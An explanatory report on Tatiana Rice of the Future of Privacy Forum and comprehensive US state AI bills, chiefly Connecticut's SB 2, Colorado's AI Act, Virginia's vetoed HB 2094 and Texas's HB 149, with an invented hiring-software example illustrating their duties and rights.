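# Tatiana Rice on Connecticut's SB 2 and other comprehensive state AI bills

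## Who is Tatiana Rice, and what kind of AI bill was she following?

Tatiana Rice leads the US legislation team of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit think tank in Washington. She follows state laws and bills on artificial intelligence. Much of her published work concerns comprehensive AI bills, which set general duties for private companies that build or use AI across many sectors, from hiring to health care. Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 (SB 2) was an early and influential example. The state senate passed it in 2024 and passed a pared-down version in 2025, but neither became law. Colorado enacted a closely related bill in May 2024.

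### Rice and her employer

Rice came to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, where she led work on biometric compliance and helped companies with data privacy litigation and investigations. In 2024 she signed her writing as deputy director for US legislation. By October 2025 she was senior director, and FPF's staff page *Tatiana Rice* still listed that title in November 2026.

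The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) gets most of its money from business. *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an FPF slide deck, lists more than 220 member companies among its supporters, alongside academics, civil society groups and five foundations. FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, said the private sector provided over 90% of its funding in a February 2025 statement attached to an earlier announcement about FPF's work with state lawmakers (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). On its legislation page, FPF says that Rice's team explains what proposals mean in law and in practice, and that FPF "does not typically support or oppose particular bills."

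Her main texts on these bills, in order:

- April 2024: Rice (2024), in *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*, summarized the bill's duties for private companies.
- April 2024: the Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* carried a signed statement in which she welcomed the Connecticut senate's vote.
- May 2024: Rice (2024) made the case for SB 2 in an opinion article for the CT Mirror, a Connecticut news site.
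- May 2024: Rice (2024), in *Colorado AI Act Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*, summarized Colorado's new law.
- July 2024: Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, explained that law in detail and raised open questions about it.
- September 2024: Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, compared the states' approaches.
- October 2025: Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, reviewed 210 bills from 42 states.
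- May 2026: the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, which her staff page lists among her posts, covered the replacement of Colorado's law.

The cheat sheets, the statement and the opinion article carry only her name. The July 2024 policy brief and the two reports are joint FPF work, so their judgments are not hers alone, although she is first author of the brief and the 2024 report. The opinion article is slightly at odds with FPF's usual neutrality. It doesn't formally endorse the bill, but almost all readers would take it as support.

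### Which systems Colorado's act covered

Colorado's act is the best guide to this type of bill because it became law and so has a settled text. Robert Rodriguez, the state senate majority leader, introduced it, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. Rice and her co-authors say in the brief that it was modeled on SB 2. The act never took effect, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), but for two years it was the American model for regulating AI by risk.

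An invented case helps show how the model works. A Denver company with 400 employees advertises a job and receives 2,000 applications. It licenses software that scores every application, and its recruiters read only the 100 highest-scoring ones. One applicant scores poorly and is rejected by email.

The Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) applied nearly all its duties to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it materially affects whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, lending or other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output is a substantial factor if it helps make the decision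 and could change the outcome.

In the Denver case a recruiter makes the final choice, but the software is high-risk because its score determines which applications a recruiter opens and can therefore alter the outcome. A tool that only found free times for interviews would probably fall outside the act, which exempted systems intended for a narrow procedural task. The act also exempted a long list of ordinary technologies, such as spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, unless they made or substantially influenced a consequential decision. Rice and colleagues conceded that critics might find this list redundant, but guessed that the sponsor wanted to be clear and to avoid the kind of complaints that California's draft rules on automated decisions had drawn for being too broad.

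A company's size mattered less under this act than under state privacy laws, which usually apply only to companies above some threshold of revenue or data. The act covered anyone doing business in Colorado who built or used a high-risk system. It treated some regulated companies as compliant, including insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms and banks under equivalent supervision.

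### What the vendor and the employer owed

The act divided responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer builds an AI system, or deliberately changes one in a way that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer uses a high-risk system. The software vendor is the developer and the Denver company is the deployer, though the company could also take on a developer's duties if it changed the software in that way.

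Both owed a duty of reasonable care, which means taking the precautions a sensible business would take against foreseeable harm. The harm was algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected characteristic, such as age, race, sex or disability. The definition did not cover a company testing its own system for bias or using it to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity.

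Colorado's duty of care is milder than the ban in California's AB 2930, a bill of the same year that would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination outright. Rice and colleagues inferred that Colorado's wording probably did not impose strict liability (liability regardless of fault), and that enforcers would weigh the circumstances and industry standards. If the Denver software turned out to mark down older applicants, the company would not automatically have broken its duty, and much would depend on what it had checked beforehand.

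According to the brief, the word "impact" in the definition covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral hits one group harder than another. In his signing statement, Polis urged lawmakers to focus on intent. For hiring software, that change would remove a large part of the protection, since a scoring model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it to.

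The vendor's main job was to inform its customers. It had to give the employer:

- a statement of the software's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate ones;
- summaries of the training data and of the software's limitations, including any risk of discrimination;
- an account of how it had tested the software and what it had done to reduce bias;
- instructions for using and monitoring the software, and whatever else the employer needed for its own assessment.

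The vendor also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and of how it managed their risks. If it learned, from its own tests or from a credible customer report, that the software had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and all known customers. The vendor could withhold trade secrets. According to Rice and colleagues, industry objected to the reporting requirement, arguing that developers are poorly placed to discover discrimination by their customers, and civil society groups saw the trade secret exception as a loophole.

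The employer had the heavier duties because it controls how the software is used on people. It first needed a risk management policy and program that named the people and procedures for finding and reducing discrimination. Whether the program was reasonable depended partly on how it compared with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and partly on the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

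The employer next had to complete an impact assessment of the software, a written review of its purpose, data, risks and safeguards. It had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it last used the software. It also had to check annually that the software was not causing discrimination, publish a statement about its high-risk systems, and notify the attorney general within 90 days if it found discrimination.

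The act did not require a particular test for bias. Rice and colleagues saw some sense in this, pointing to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires specific audits of hiring tools and has faced criticism for relying on undeveloped or unsuitable metrics. They also reported the opposite worry, that companies would have too much freedom to declare their own systems fair. The company in the Denver case, for example, could compare how often men and women reach the top 100 or check whether scores predict job performance equally well for both, and the two tests may disagree.

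Small employers had lighter duties. A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the policy, the assessment and the public statement if it did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and passed on any suitable assessment from the developer. (Rice's cheat sheet incorrectly put the limit at "50 or fewer"; the later brief correctly put it at fewer than fifty.) These employers still owed reasonable care and had to notify applicants. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator behind SB 2, had defended the same kind of exemption by arguing that small firms often buy ready-made tools. As a counterpoint, the brief cited a federal action over the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of ready-made AI systems without adequate testing.

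### What a rejected applicant could demand

Before the decision, the Denver company had to tell applicants that it was using the software. The notice had to explain the system's purpose and the nature of the decision, describe the system in plain language and give contact details. If applicants had a right under Colorado's privacy law to opt out of certain kinds of profiling, the notice also had to mention that right.

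After the rejection, the applicant gained three further entitlements:

- **Explanation.** The company had to state the principal reasons for the decision, how and how far the software contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from.
- **Correction.** If the software had misread two years of employment as a gap, say, she could have the error put right.
- **Appeal.** She could contest the result, with review by a human being where "technically feasible," unless an appeal was not in her best interest, for instance because delay might endanger her life.

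None of this guaranteed her an interview, and the limits of the appeal were unclear. In its summary of the brief, the Future of Privacy Forum's *A First for AI* raised the question of whether cost or a lack of resources could make human review infeasible. This would have mattered to the Denver company, which had 1,900 unread applications.

### Enforcement, presumptions and defenses

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and a violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under state consumer law. The applicant could not sue under the act, but she kept her existing rights under civil rights law, and the act's protections for businesses did not apply in a civil rights case.

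The first of those protections was a rebuttable presumption. A company that followed the steps in the act and any rules the attorney general made would be presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. With a policy, an assessment and proper notices, the Denver company would start with that presumption in its favor.

An affirmative defense works differently, because the business must prove the facts that let it escape liability. Under the act, it had to show that it had discovered and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework, such as NIST's together with a related international standard. Many state bills instead offer a right to cure, which gives a business a period to fix a violation before it faces a penalty. Colorado's act had no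 such period, but the 2024 version of SB 2 had a temporary one.

Even specialists were unsure how all this would fit with existing discrimination law. Rice and colleagues asked whether a person could use information disclosed under the act to support a civil rights claim, and whether a company could cite its compliance as a defense against one. They thought courts might have to settle these questions if lawmakers or the attorney general did not.

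### The multistate working group

Connecticut's bill resembled Colorado's act because the two had shared origins. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems* traces the act to consultations led by Rodriguez and Maroney, including a bipartisan group of state policymakers that FPF convened in 2023. Rice credited Maroney with convening the group, whereas FPF describes itself as the convener and Maroney as chair of the steering committee.

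By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, its purpose was to build a shared understanding of new technology. Outside experts spoke at some sessions, and Rice was the contact for those who wanted to present. Other sessions were open only to lawmakers and their staff. Participants agreed to keep the details of discussions private. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that members from several states had also spent a year working together to prevent a patchwork of conflicting laws while Congress had yet to act.

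The group endorsed no model bill, though members could file their own bills, and several did. Its eleven-person steering committee consisted of seven Democratic lawmakers, three Republican lawmakers and an official of California's privacy agency. Besides Maroney, it included Rodriguez of Colorado, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, each of whom sponsored a major AI bill in their own state. FPF stopped coordinating the group in February 2025, after opponents of state AI legislation attacked FPF's role.

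## What did Connecticut's SB 2 propose, and why did it fail twice?

Connecticut regulated its own agencies' use of AI before it tried to regulate business. According to CT Mirror, the state House gave unanimous final approval to a bill on government AI in May 2023, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it. The law, Public Act 23-16, required the state's administrative services department to publish a yearly inventory of agencies' AI systems. The inventory had to show what each system did, whether it made or supported decisions, and whether anyone had assessed its impact beforehand. From February 2024 the department also had to keep checking that no system caused unlawful discrimination. Both requirements are still in force, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) added to the inventory.

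According to Rice, the 2023 law also created a working group to recommend rules for private companies. Senator James Maroney, who had written that law, then wrote SB 2. Lamont had accepted rules for his own government but opposed SB 2's rules for business.

### The 2024 bill

According to Rice's summary, the 2024 bill would have taken effect on February 1, 2026. Its core closely resembled Colorado's act. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, developers to document their systems, and deployers to assess them every year. It would also have given people rights to notice, reasons, correction and appeal.

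Here too, only the attorney general could enforce the rules. Companies would have had 60 days to fix an alleged violation, but only during the law's first five months, from February through June 30, 2026.

As in Colorado, a company that followed NIST's risk framework had a defense only if it had also found and fixed the violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's announcement mentioned only the framework, but Rice's cheat sheet included the other conditions.

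SB 2 went further than Colorado's act in some respects. It counted criminal assessments among consequential decisions, and it required developers, including those of general-purpose models, to mark synthetic content so that people could detect it. It also dealt with political deepfakes, fake intimate images and workforce training. In other respects it was milder. Colorado offered no right to cure, and Rice's summary of SB 2 mentions a duty to give the attorney general documents on request but no duty to report discrimination unprompted, as Colorado required. (A two-page summary may simply have left that out.)

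The bill also had to account for the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state's civil rights agency, which could still act under existing discrimination law. A company that followed every step in the bill would have been presumed to have used reasonable care in a case brought by the attorney general, but not in one brought by the commission. The attorney general could not have brought a case over conduct that the commission was already pursuing.

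### Rice's case for the bill and Lamont's case against it

The state senate passed SB 2 on April 24, 2024. The next day, Rice said in the Future of Privacy Forum's statement that the bill was already emerging as a foundation for AI governance across the country, and that she looked forward to working with Maroney to refine it. Her opinion article followed in May, while the bill was pending in the House.

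The article's longest argument was that the bill had been drafted carefully. Rice wrote that state agencies, lawmakers from both parties and a wide range of outside groups had shaped it. After Maroney introduced it, dozens of experts, companies, health care organizations and trade associations had contributed to further changes. The bill also drew on corporate practice, federal guidance and the European Union's AI Act.

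This is a good answer to anyone who thought the bill was hasty or amateurish, but Lamont's main complaint was about timing. His office said in 2024 that AI was a "fast-moving space" and that the state should get the rules right and not "stymie innovation," CT Mirror reported. Wide consultation can improve a bill's wording, but it can't show that it's the right time to pass the bill.

Rice also presented going first as an advantage, because Connecticut could set a standard for other states. Lamont's administration saw it as a drawback. Daniel O'Keefe, his economic development commissioner, argued in 2025 that a state with 1% of the US population should not be among the first few to regulate AI.

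Rice's claim that the bill would give businesses certainty was only partly convincing. The bill would have specified which precautions counted in a company's favor, which existing discrimination law did not do. But it relied on phrases such as "reasonable care" and "technically feasible," and two months later Rice co-wrote a brief on Colorado's act that listed several unanswered questions about similar wording. Colorado's lawmakers then replaced their act before it took effect, so companies that had prepared early gained little certainty.

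Rice called new rules for private AI "as inevitable as they are necessary," pointing to more than 50 state bills and to statements from federal and state enforcers. Colorado's governor signed his state's act the same month, which seemed to support her prediction. It was half right in Connecticut, which regulated private AI two years later but without SB 2's general duties. The number of pending bills was weak evidence, because most bills fail.

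She conceded that businesses would need help to comply and that lawmakers would have to revisit the law as the technology changed. Lamont was not satisfied and threatened a veto. House Speaker Matt Ritter, a fellow Democrat, then declined to call the bill for a vote.

### Three versions in 2025

Maroney tried again in 2025 with a bill of the same number. The legislature's General Law Committee, which he co-chaired, held a hearing on February 26 and approved a revised text on March 21.

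The committee's text kept the core of the earlier bill. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), the text would have imposed a duty of reasonable care from October 1, 2026 on developers, deployers and a new category, integrators. An integrator builds someone else's high-risk system into its own product without substantially changing the system. For example, a payroll company would be an integrator if it added another firm's applicant-scoring tool to its software. The company would have needed a contract with the tool's developer, and could have agreed to take over the developer's duty to supply documentation.

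Several changes made the text easier on business than the 2024 version:

- An AI output was a substantial factor only if it altered the outcome of a decision. In 2024 it was enough that the output helped make the decision and could alter the outcome.
- An output did not count if a person took part in the data processing behind it, meaningfully considered the data and had authority to change the result.
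- Violators had a one-year grace period in which they could fix problems.

The exception for human involvement might have let the Denver company from the earlier example escape the rules by having a recruiter review the data behind each score. The attorney general would then have had to argue about whether that review was meaningful. A developer would have had to notify the attorney general of discrimination only if its system had probably discriminated against at least 1,000 people. The Denver company had 2,000 applicants, so the software would have had to discriminate against half of them before this employer's case alone triggered a report.

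The February hearing was on the original committee bill, before these revisions. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) summarizes the testimony. The Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities strongly supported the bill, arguing that AI systems learn from data shaped by past discrimination and so need consistent oversight. Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, also supported it, as did Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist at the University of New Haven, who thought it balanced consumer protection with innovation. The state's Freedom of Information Commission wanted the bill to go further, including by giving the public access to the information that developers gave deployers.

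O'Keefe liked the bill's plans for training and economic development but objected to its first ten sections, which contained the regulation. He said these sections were complex and the discrimination rules were unnecessary, and he feared companies would leave the state rather than comply. If Congress did not act, he preferred a regional approach. Lamont had his own bill, SB 1249, which built on existing law.

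O'Keefe's point about existing law has some merit, since SB 2 covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. But a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software scored her is unlikely to bring a claim, and one who does know will struggle to show how it treated other people. The bill's notices and assessments were meant to address both problems.

SB 2 lost its main regulatory provisions before the senate passed it. On May 14, Maroney first announced that he had rewritten two sections on algorithmic discrimination to encourage precautions instead of requiring them. Pluribus News reported in *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill* that he removed both sections hours before the vote. The CT Mirror described a late-night deal that won votes from both parties but left open whether Lamont would accept the result.

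By the time of the vote, the senate had removed the duty of care, the separate requirements for developers, integrators and deployers, and the rules on general-purpose models and synthetic content, according to a second analysis by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research dated the following day. The remaining provisions mostly required disclosure. Businesses would still have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious. Deployers of high-risk systems would have to notify people before a consequential decision and explain an adverse one afterwards.

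People could still correct wrong data, but they could appeal a decision only if it rested on incorrect personal data. This excluded the kind of case that had motivated the bill. An applicant marked down by software because of her age would have received an explanation, but she could not have appealed if her data was accurate. The list of consequential decisions no longer included insurance, and health care providers and health plans covered by federal privacy rules were exempt from the disclosure duties.

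Lamont threatened to veto this version too, and Ritter again kept the bill off the House floor. O'Keefe had complained that SB 2's message to companies would be, "Because we don't understand this yet, you can't innovate here." That fits the committee's text better than the Senate's, which mostly required businesses to explain what they were doing. The duty of care therefore can't have been the administration's only objection. It seems to have disliked any broad AI law for business at that stage, however light.

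SB 2 passed the Senate in both years, but the House never voted on it, so nobody knows whether it had a majority there.

### What Connecticut passed instead

Some of the ideas in SB 2 became law in 2025 by other routes. The state made it a crime to share synthetic intimate images without consent and put $500,000 into an online AI academy. SB 1295, which amended the state's privacy law, gave people a right to opt out of having their personal data used in automated systems that make significant decisions about them, and a right to question such decisions, CT Mirror reported. Companies that collect sensitive data must also say whether they use personal data to train large language models. The opt-out covers insurance, health care and criminal justice, which the senate's version of SB 2 left out of its list of decisions.

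In 2026 Maroney brought a different kind of bill, SB 5. The Senate passed it on April 21, the House passed it on May 1 and Lamont signed it on May 27, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's official history. It became Public Act 26-15. The General Assembly's *Vote for SB-5 Roll Call Number 176* (2026) records a House vote of 131 to 17, and Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026) gives the Senate vote as 32 to 4. The CT Mirror reported that several House Republicans said the bill had dealt with many of their worries about small businesses.

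SB 5 is long but does not impose general duties across sectors. FPF's *SB 5 in Five*, an explainer that does not quote Rice, contrasts its set of targeted rules with the single framework for high-risk AI that SB 2 had proposed. For hiring and chatbots, the four texts compare as follows:

| | SB 2, 2024 | SB 2, committee, 2025 | SB 2, senate, 2025 | Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Developers and deployers | Developers, integrators and deployers | None | None |
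| Impact assessments by employers | Every year and after major changes | Before use and after major changes | None | None |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction, appeal | Reasons; correction and appeal if data were wrong | Reasons; correction and appeal if data were wrong | No new right to reasons or an appeal |
| Chatbots | Must disclose that they are AI | Must disclose that they are AI | Must disclose that they are AI | Disclosure and safety rules for AI companions |

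If the Denver company were in Hartford, the new law would require it, from October 2027, to give applicants written notice before making a decision. The notice has to name the software and explain its purpose, the kinds of personal data it uses, where that data came from and how the software assesses that data. Naming the software is a small but useful addition because it lets applicants and journalists connect complaints about the same tool. These rules don't require the company to give rejected applicants anything further.

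The law also covers fewer tools than SB 2 did in 2024. A score counts as a substantial factor only if it "meaningfully alters" the outcome, which FPF notes is narrower than the wording of Colorado's 2024 act. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules. He may allow 60 days to fix violations that occur through the end of 2027, a period that includes only the first three months in which employers must send notices.

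The act protects against biased hiring software mainly by changing the state's existing discrimination law. An employer facing a complaint can't use its reliance on an automated tool as a defense. The act also allows the civil rights commission and the courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including how good and how recent the tests were and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test their software but doesn't require them to. This approach is close to the one that Maroney had announced and then dropped on the day of the 2025 vote. The rule for public bodies is stricter. A state agency that buys an AI system must complete an impact assessment and post it online at least 60 days before using the system.

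The chatbot rules are stricter than anything in SB 2, but they apply to fewer products. SB 2 would have required a simple disclosure from almost any AI system that dealt with consumers. The new rules, which start on January 1, 2027, cover AI companions, meaning systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over time. Ordinary customer service bots are exempt. Operators of companions must:

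- use evidence-based methods to detect expressions that clearly indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, and refer the user to help;
- prevent the system from claiming to be human;
- if a reasonable user might take it for a person, disclose that it is AI, either constantly on screen or at least every three hours for adults and every hour for minors;
- prevent romantic or sexual interactions with minors, and manipulative techniques to keep them talking.

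Other parts of the act protect whistleblowers at companies that train the largest AI models, require employers to say whether mass layoffs are related to AI, and restrict personalized social media feeds for minors. Some provisions took effect on October 1, 2026 (Lockhart, 2026, *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1*).

Lamont gave his reasons in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026), saying that the state could no longer wait for Washington and that the bill balanced protecting children, treating workers fairly and promoting innovation. Most of his statement was about children and social media, and he did not explain why his objections to SB 2 no longer applied.

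Most likely, the bill had changed more than his views had. His office had helped write it, it contained no duty of care, and it included protections for children that he wanted. It also offered businesses the prospect of lighter regulation through a "sandbox," a program in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. His office said the act establishes this program, but the text only orders a plan for one, with recommendations due by January 2028. Connecticut would also no longer be going first. By then, eight other states had laws on companion chatbots, according to FPF, and California and Illinois had already changed their employment or civil rights laws to deal with automated decisions at work.

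## What happened to similar bills in Virginia and Texas?

Virginia's legislature passed a comprehensive AI bill in 2025, which Connecticut's never did, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Texas started with a similar bill but enacted a very different law, which bans a few intentional abuses of AI and drops nearly all the duties in the Colorado model. The sponsors of the two bills, Virginia Democrat Michelle Lopes Maldonado and Texas Republican Giovanni Capriglione, both belonged to the multistate working group.

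### How Virginia narrowed the Colorado model

Maldonado's bill, HB 2094, kept the main parts of Colorado's act, including the duty of reasonable care and impact assessments. In an analysis quoted in the Transparency Coalition's *Victory in Virginia* (2025), Rice called the bill similar in structure to Colorado's act but "notably narrower in scope." The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), supports her description, with most of the narrowing in the definitions.

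Unlike Colorado's law, Virginia's bill counted an AI output as a substantial factor only if it was the "principal basis" for a decision. That meant using the output without human review or involvement, "or" without meaningful consideration by a human. The "or" is ambiguous. If the absence of either was enough for the bill to apply, it would still have covered a company whose manager approved the software's choices unthinkingly. If both had to be absent, any human involvement would have exempted the company, and the bill would have covered little beyond fully automated decisions.

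The system also had to be "specifically intended" for such decisions, so whether the bill covered it would have depended a good deal on how the vendor described it. The bill exempted tools intended for a preparatory task before an assessment. It also exempted databases, spreadsheets and similar technologies outright, whereas Colorado's exemption was conditional.

If the Denver company had been in Richmond, the score would have looked like the principal basis for rejecting the 1,900 applications its recruiters never open. But the company could have argued that ranking applications only prepares for the recruiters' own assessment.

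It was also unclear whether job applicants counted as "consumers," the people the bill protected. The definition covered Virginia residents acting in an individual or household context and excluded anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. Law360's *Virginia AI Bills Could Serve As Nationwide Model*, which discussed an earlier draft, noted that Virginia's privacy law uses the same wording and excludes employees. But the final text listed "access to employment" among consequential decisions, which would mean almost nothing if applicants were not consumers. For this reason, the law firm Ogletree Deakins thought the bill potentially covered hiring. That seems the better reading, especially as the bill told courts to interpret consumers' rights broadly and exemptions narrowly. An existing employee denied a promotion by software would have had a weaker claim.

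Even if the bill covered applicants, many rejected applicants would have received no explanation. A deployer would have had to give reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal only if the adverse decision relied on personal data beyond what the person had provided directly. If the software rejected an applicant based on her résumé, she would have had none of these rights. She would still have received a notice describing the system, including which personal characteristics it measured and why they mattered to the decision.

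The list of consequential decisions also differed. Andrews pointed out in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that it left out government services such as Medicaid and food assistance. It included parole, probation and marital status, but the bill did not treat government bodies as deployers, so a parole board using AI would have had no duties under it.

Deployers had to complete an impact assessment before first using a system and before using a significant update, but not every year. A system that conformed to NIST's risk framework or another recognized one was presumed to meet the related requirements, which gave such frameworks more weight than they had in Colorado.

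Rice also said that Virginia, unlike Colorado, did not require companies to report to the attorney general or make public disclosures. She was right about reports, because a company that discovered discrimination had no general duty to tell anyone in government, although the attorney general could demand its records during an investigation. Her statement about public disclosures was true of developers, but each deployer had to make "clear and readily available" a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination.

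Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. Before suing, he had to discuss with the company whether it could fix the violation, and he could then choose to give it 45 days to do so. In deciding, he had to consider factors such as the number of violations, the company's size and the likelihood of injury to the public. This right to cure had no end date. A company could also defend itself by showing that it had found the violation, fixed it within 45 days, notified him and mitigated any harm, and that it otherwise complied with the bill.

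The ordinary penalty was at most $1,000 per violation, plus costs and legal fees. The $1,000 to $10,000 range that Andrews reported applied only to willful violations. Each violation counted separately, so if a court treated every missing notice as a violation, an employer that failed to notify 2,000 applicants could have faced a penalty of up to $2 million, even if it hadn't acted willfully.

### Youngkin's veto and the complaint from the other side

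The House approved the bill's first version by 51 to 47 on February 4, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025). The Senate passed an amended version by 21 to 19 on February 19, and the House accepted it the next day by 52 to 46. Maldonado told a committee that she had worked on the bill with dozens of interested groups for over a year, and that each had won some points and lost others. Andrews reported that representatives of Verizon and the state's broadband association eventually supported the amended bill.

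Youngkin vetoed it on March 24. Like Lamont in Connecticut, he had accepted rules for his own government's use of AI, in a 2024 executive order. He argued in his *Governor's Veto* (2025) that existing laws already protected consumers, that the bill's "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-moving industry, and that it would especially burden small firms and startups. He also warned of lost jobs and investment, but did not estimate the cost of compliance.

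O'Keefe had made the same argument about existing law against SB 2, but there too, the bill's notices and records would have helped uncover discrimination that was already unlawful. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a similar argument to Youngkin's, adding that it is often hard to tell whether the discrimination comes from the training data or from the person who signs off on the decision. That difficulty is a reason to keep records of how a system works and how people use it.

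The charge that the bill was too rigid was weaker. Its central duty was to use reasonable care, and it referred to the latest versions of NIST's framework and a related international standard, so what companies were expected to do would have changed as those documents did. The bill did contain long, fixed lists of what companies had to document, but a company could use one assessment for several comparable systems or reuse one prepared for another law.

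Youngkin had a stronger case about small firms. Unlike Colorado's act, the final text had no exemption for them. A ten-person lender in Virginia would have needed a risk policy and an impact assessment for a high-risk system unless one of the exemptions for financial companies applied. The attorney general could have considered a company's size, but only after a violation, when deciding whether to let the company fix it.

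An amendment could have solved much of this problem. Youngkin had the power to return the bill with changes, and Maldonado had said she was open to them. An exemption like Colorado's would have helped small deployers, though not startups that develop AI. Youngkin vetoed the bill instead, which suggests that he objected to the framework itself and not only to its effect on small firms.

Some consumer advocates opposed the bill as too weak. In a letter of February 16, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) as *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), they asked senators to amend the bill or oppose it. EPIC later complained that the bill's many loopholes would let companies decide that it did not apply to them. It also objected to the exemptions for insurance and health care.

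Much of this criticism was fair. The "principal basis" test and the exemption for preparatory tasks gave companies room to argue that the bill did not cover them. The health care exemption was very loose, since it covered any company that "facilitates or engages in" telehealth. Read literally, it would have freed a hospital that offers video appointments even from the rules on hiring software. A company relying on an exemption had to prove that it qualified, which provided some protection against abuse.

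EPIC's and Youngkin's complaints could both be true. A large company could have paid lawyers to fit its decisions into an exemption, while a small one without legal staff might have done all the paperwork.

The House sustained the veto on April 2, 2025. HB 2094 was the only standalone bill on private high-risk AI to pass a legislature that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025). According to the preview, which lists Rice as its contact but not as an author, the veto could signal resistance to other similarly broad bills. Two of Maldonado's other AI bills, on labeling AI-generated content and on opting out of AI training, had gone to a legislative commission for further study.

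### Two very different Texas bills

Capriglione introduced his first bill, HB 1709, on December 23, 2024. Fortune (2025) predicted a furious battle over it. The bill that later replaced HB 1709 kept its title, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA).

The first bill, Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709*, was stricter than Colorado's act in several respects. It proposed a duty of reasonable care for distributors as well as developers and deployers. A developer that had reason to believe its system broke the rules would have had to correct it immediately, and withdraw or recall it if necessary. Developers would also have had to keep detailed records of the data used to train generative AI. The bill's list of consequential decisions also covered utilities, transportation and elections.

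But the bill exempted every small business as defined by the US Small Business Administration, whose size limits vary by industry and can include manufacturers with several hundred employees. An AI output was a substantial factor only if it was likely to alter the outcome and weighed more heavily than anything else in the decision. If the Denver company had been in Austin and too large for the exemption, its software would probably have met that test, because the score alone determines which applications recruiters open. As in Virginia, though, the definition of "consumer" excluded people acting in an employment context, which left some doubt about whether the bill covered job applicants.

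HB 1709 died without passing either chamber, according to BillTrack50. By then Capriglione had already filed a replacement, HB 149, on March 14, 2025, the date given in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). The final version, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, dropped most of the duties on private companies:

| | HB 1709, as filed | HB 149, as enacted |
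|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Developers, distributors and deployers | None |
| Developer's report to deployers | Uses, limitations, risks and training data | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial modifications | None |
| Risk management policy | Developers and deployers | None |
| Notice to consumers | From companies whose high-risk systems interact with them | From government agencies and health care providers |
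| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Ban on systems intended to discriminate unlawfully |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |

The new bill's coverage of small businesses matters less because it gives them so few duties. It passed the House 146 to 3 and the Senate 31 to 0, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 121 to 17. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

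### Bans that depend on intent

For most private companies, the important part of HB 149 is a short set of bans. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system:

- in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or other self-harm, violence or crime;
- with the sole intent of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution;
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group.

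The act also bans developing or distributing systems with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or certain sexual deepfakes, and it bans systems that hold sexual conversations while posing as a child.

"Sole intent" is a demanding standard because a company that builds a product to make money has a purpose besides violating people's rights, even if it knows that customers will use the product to violate them.

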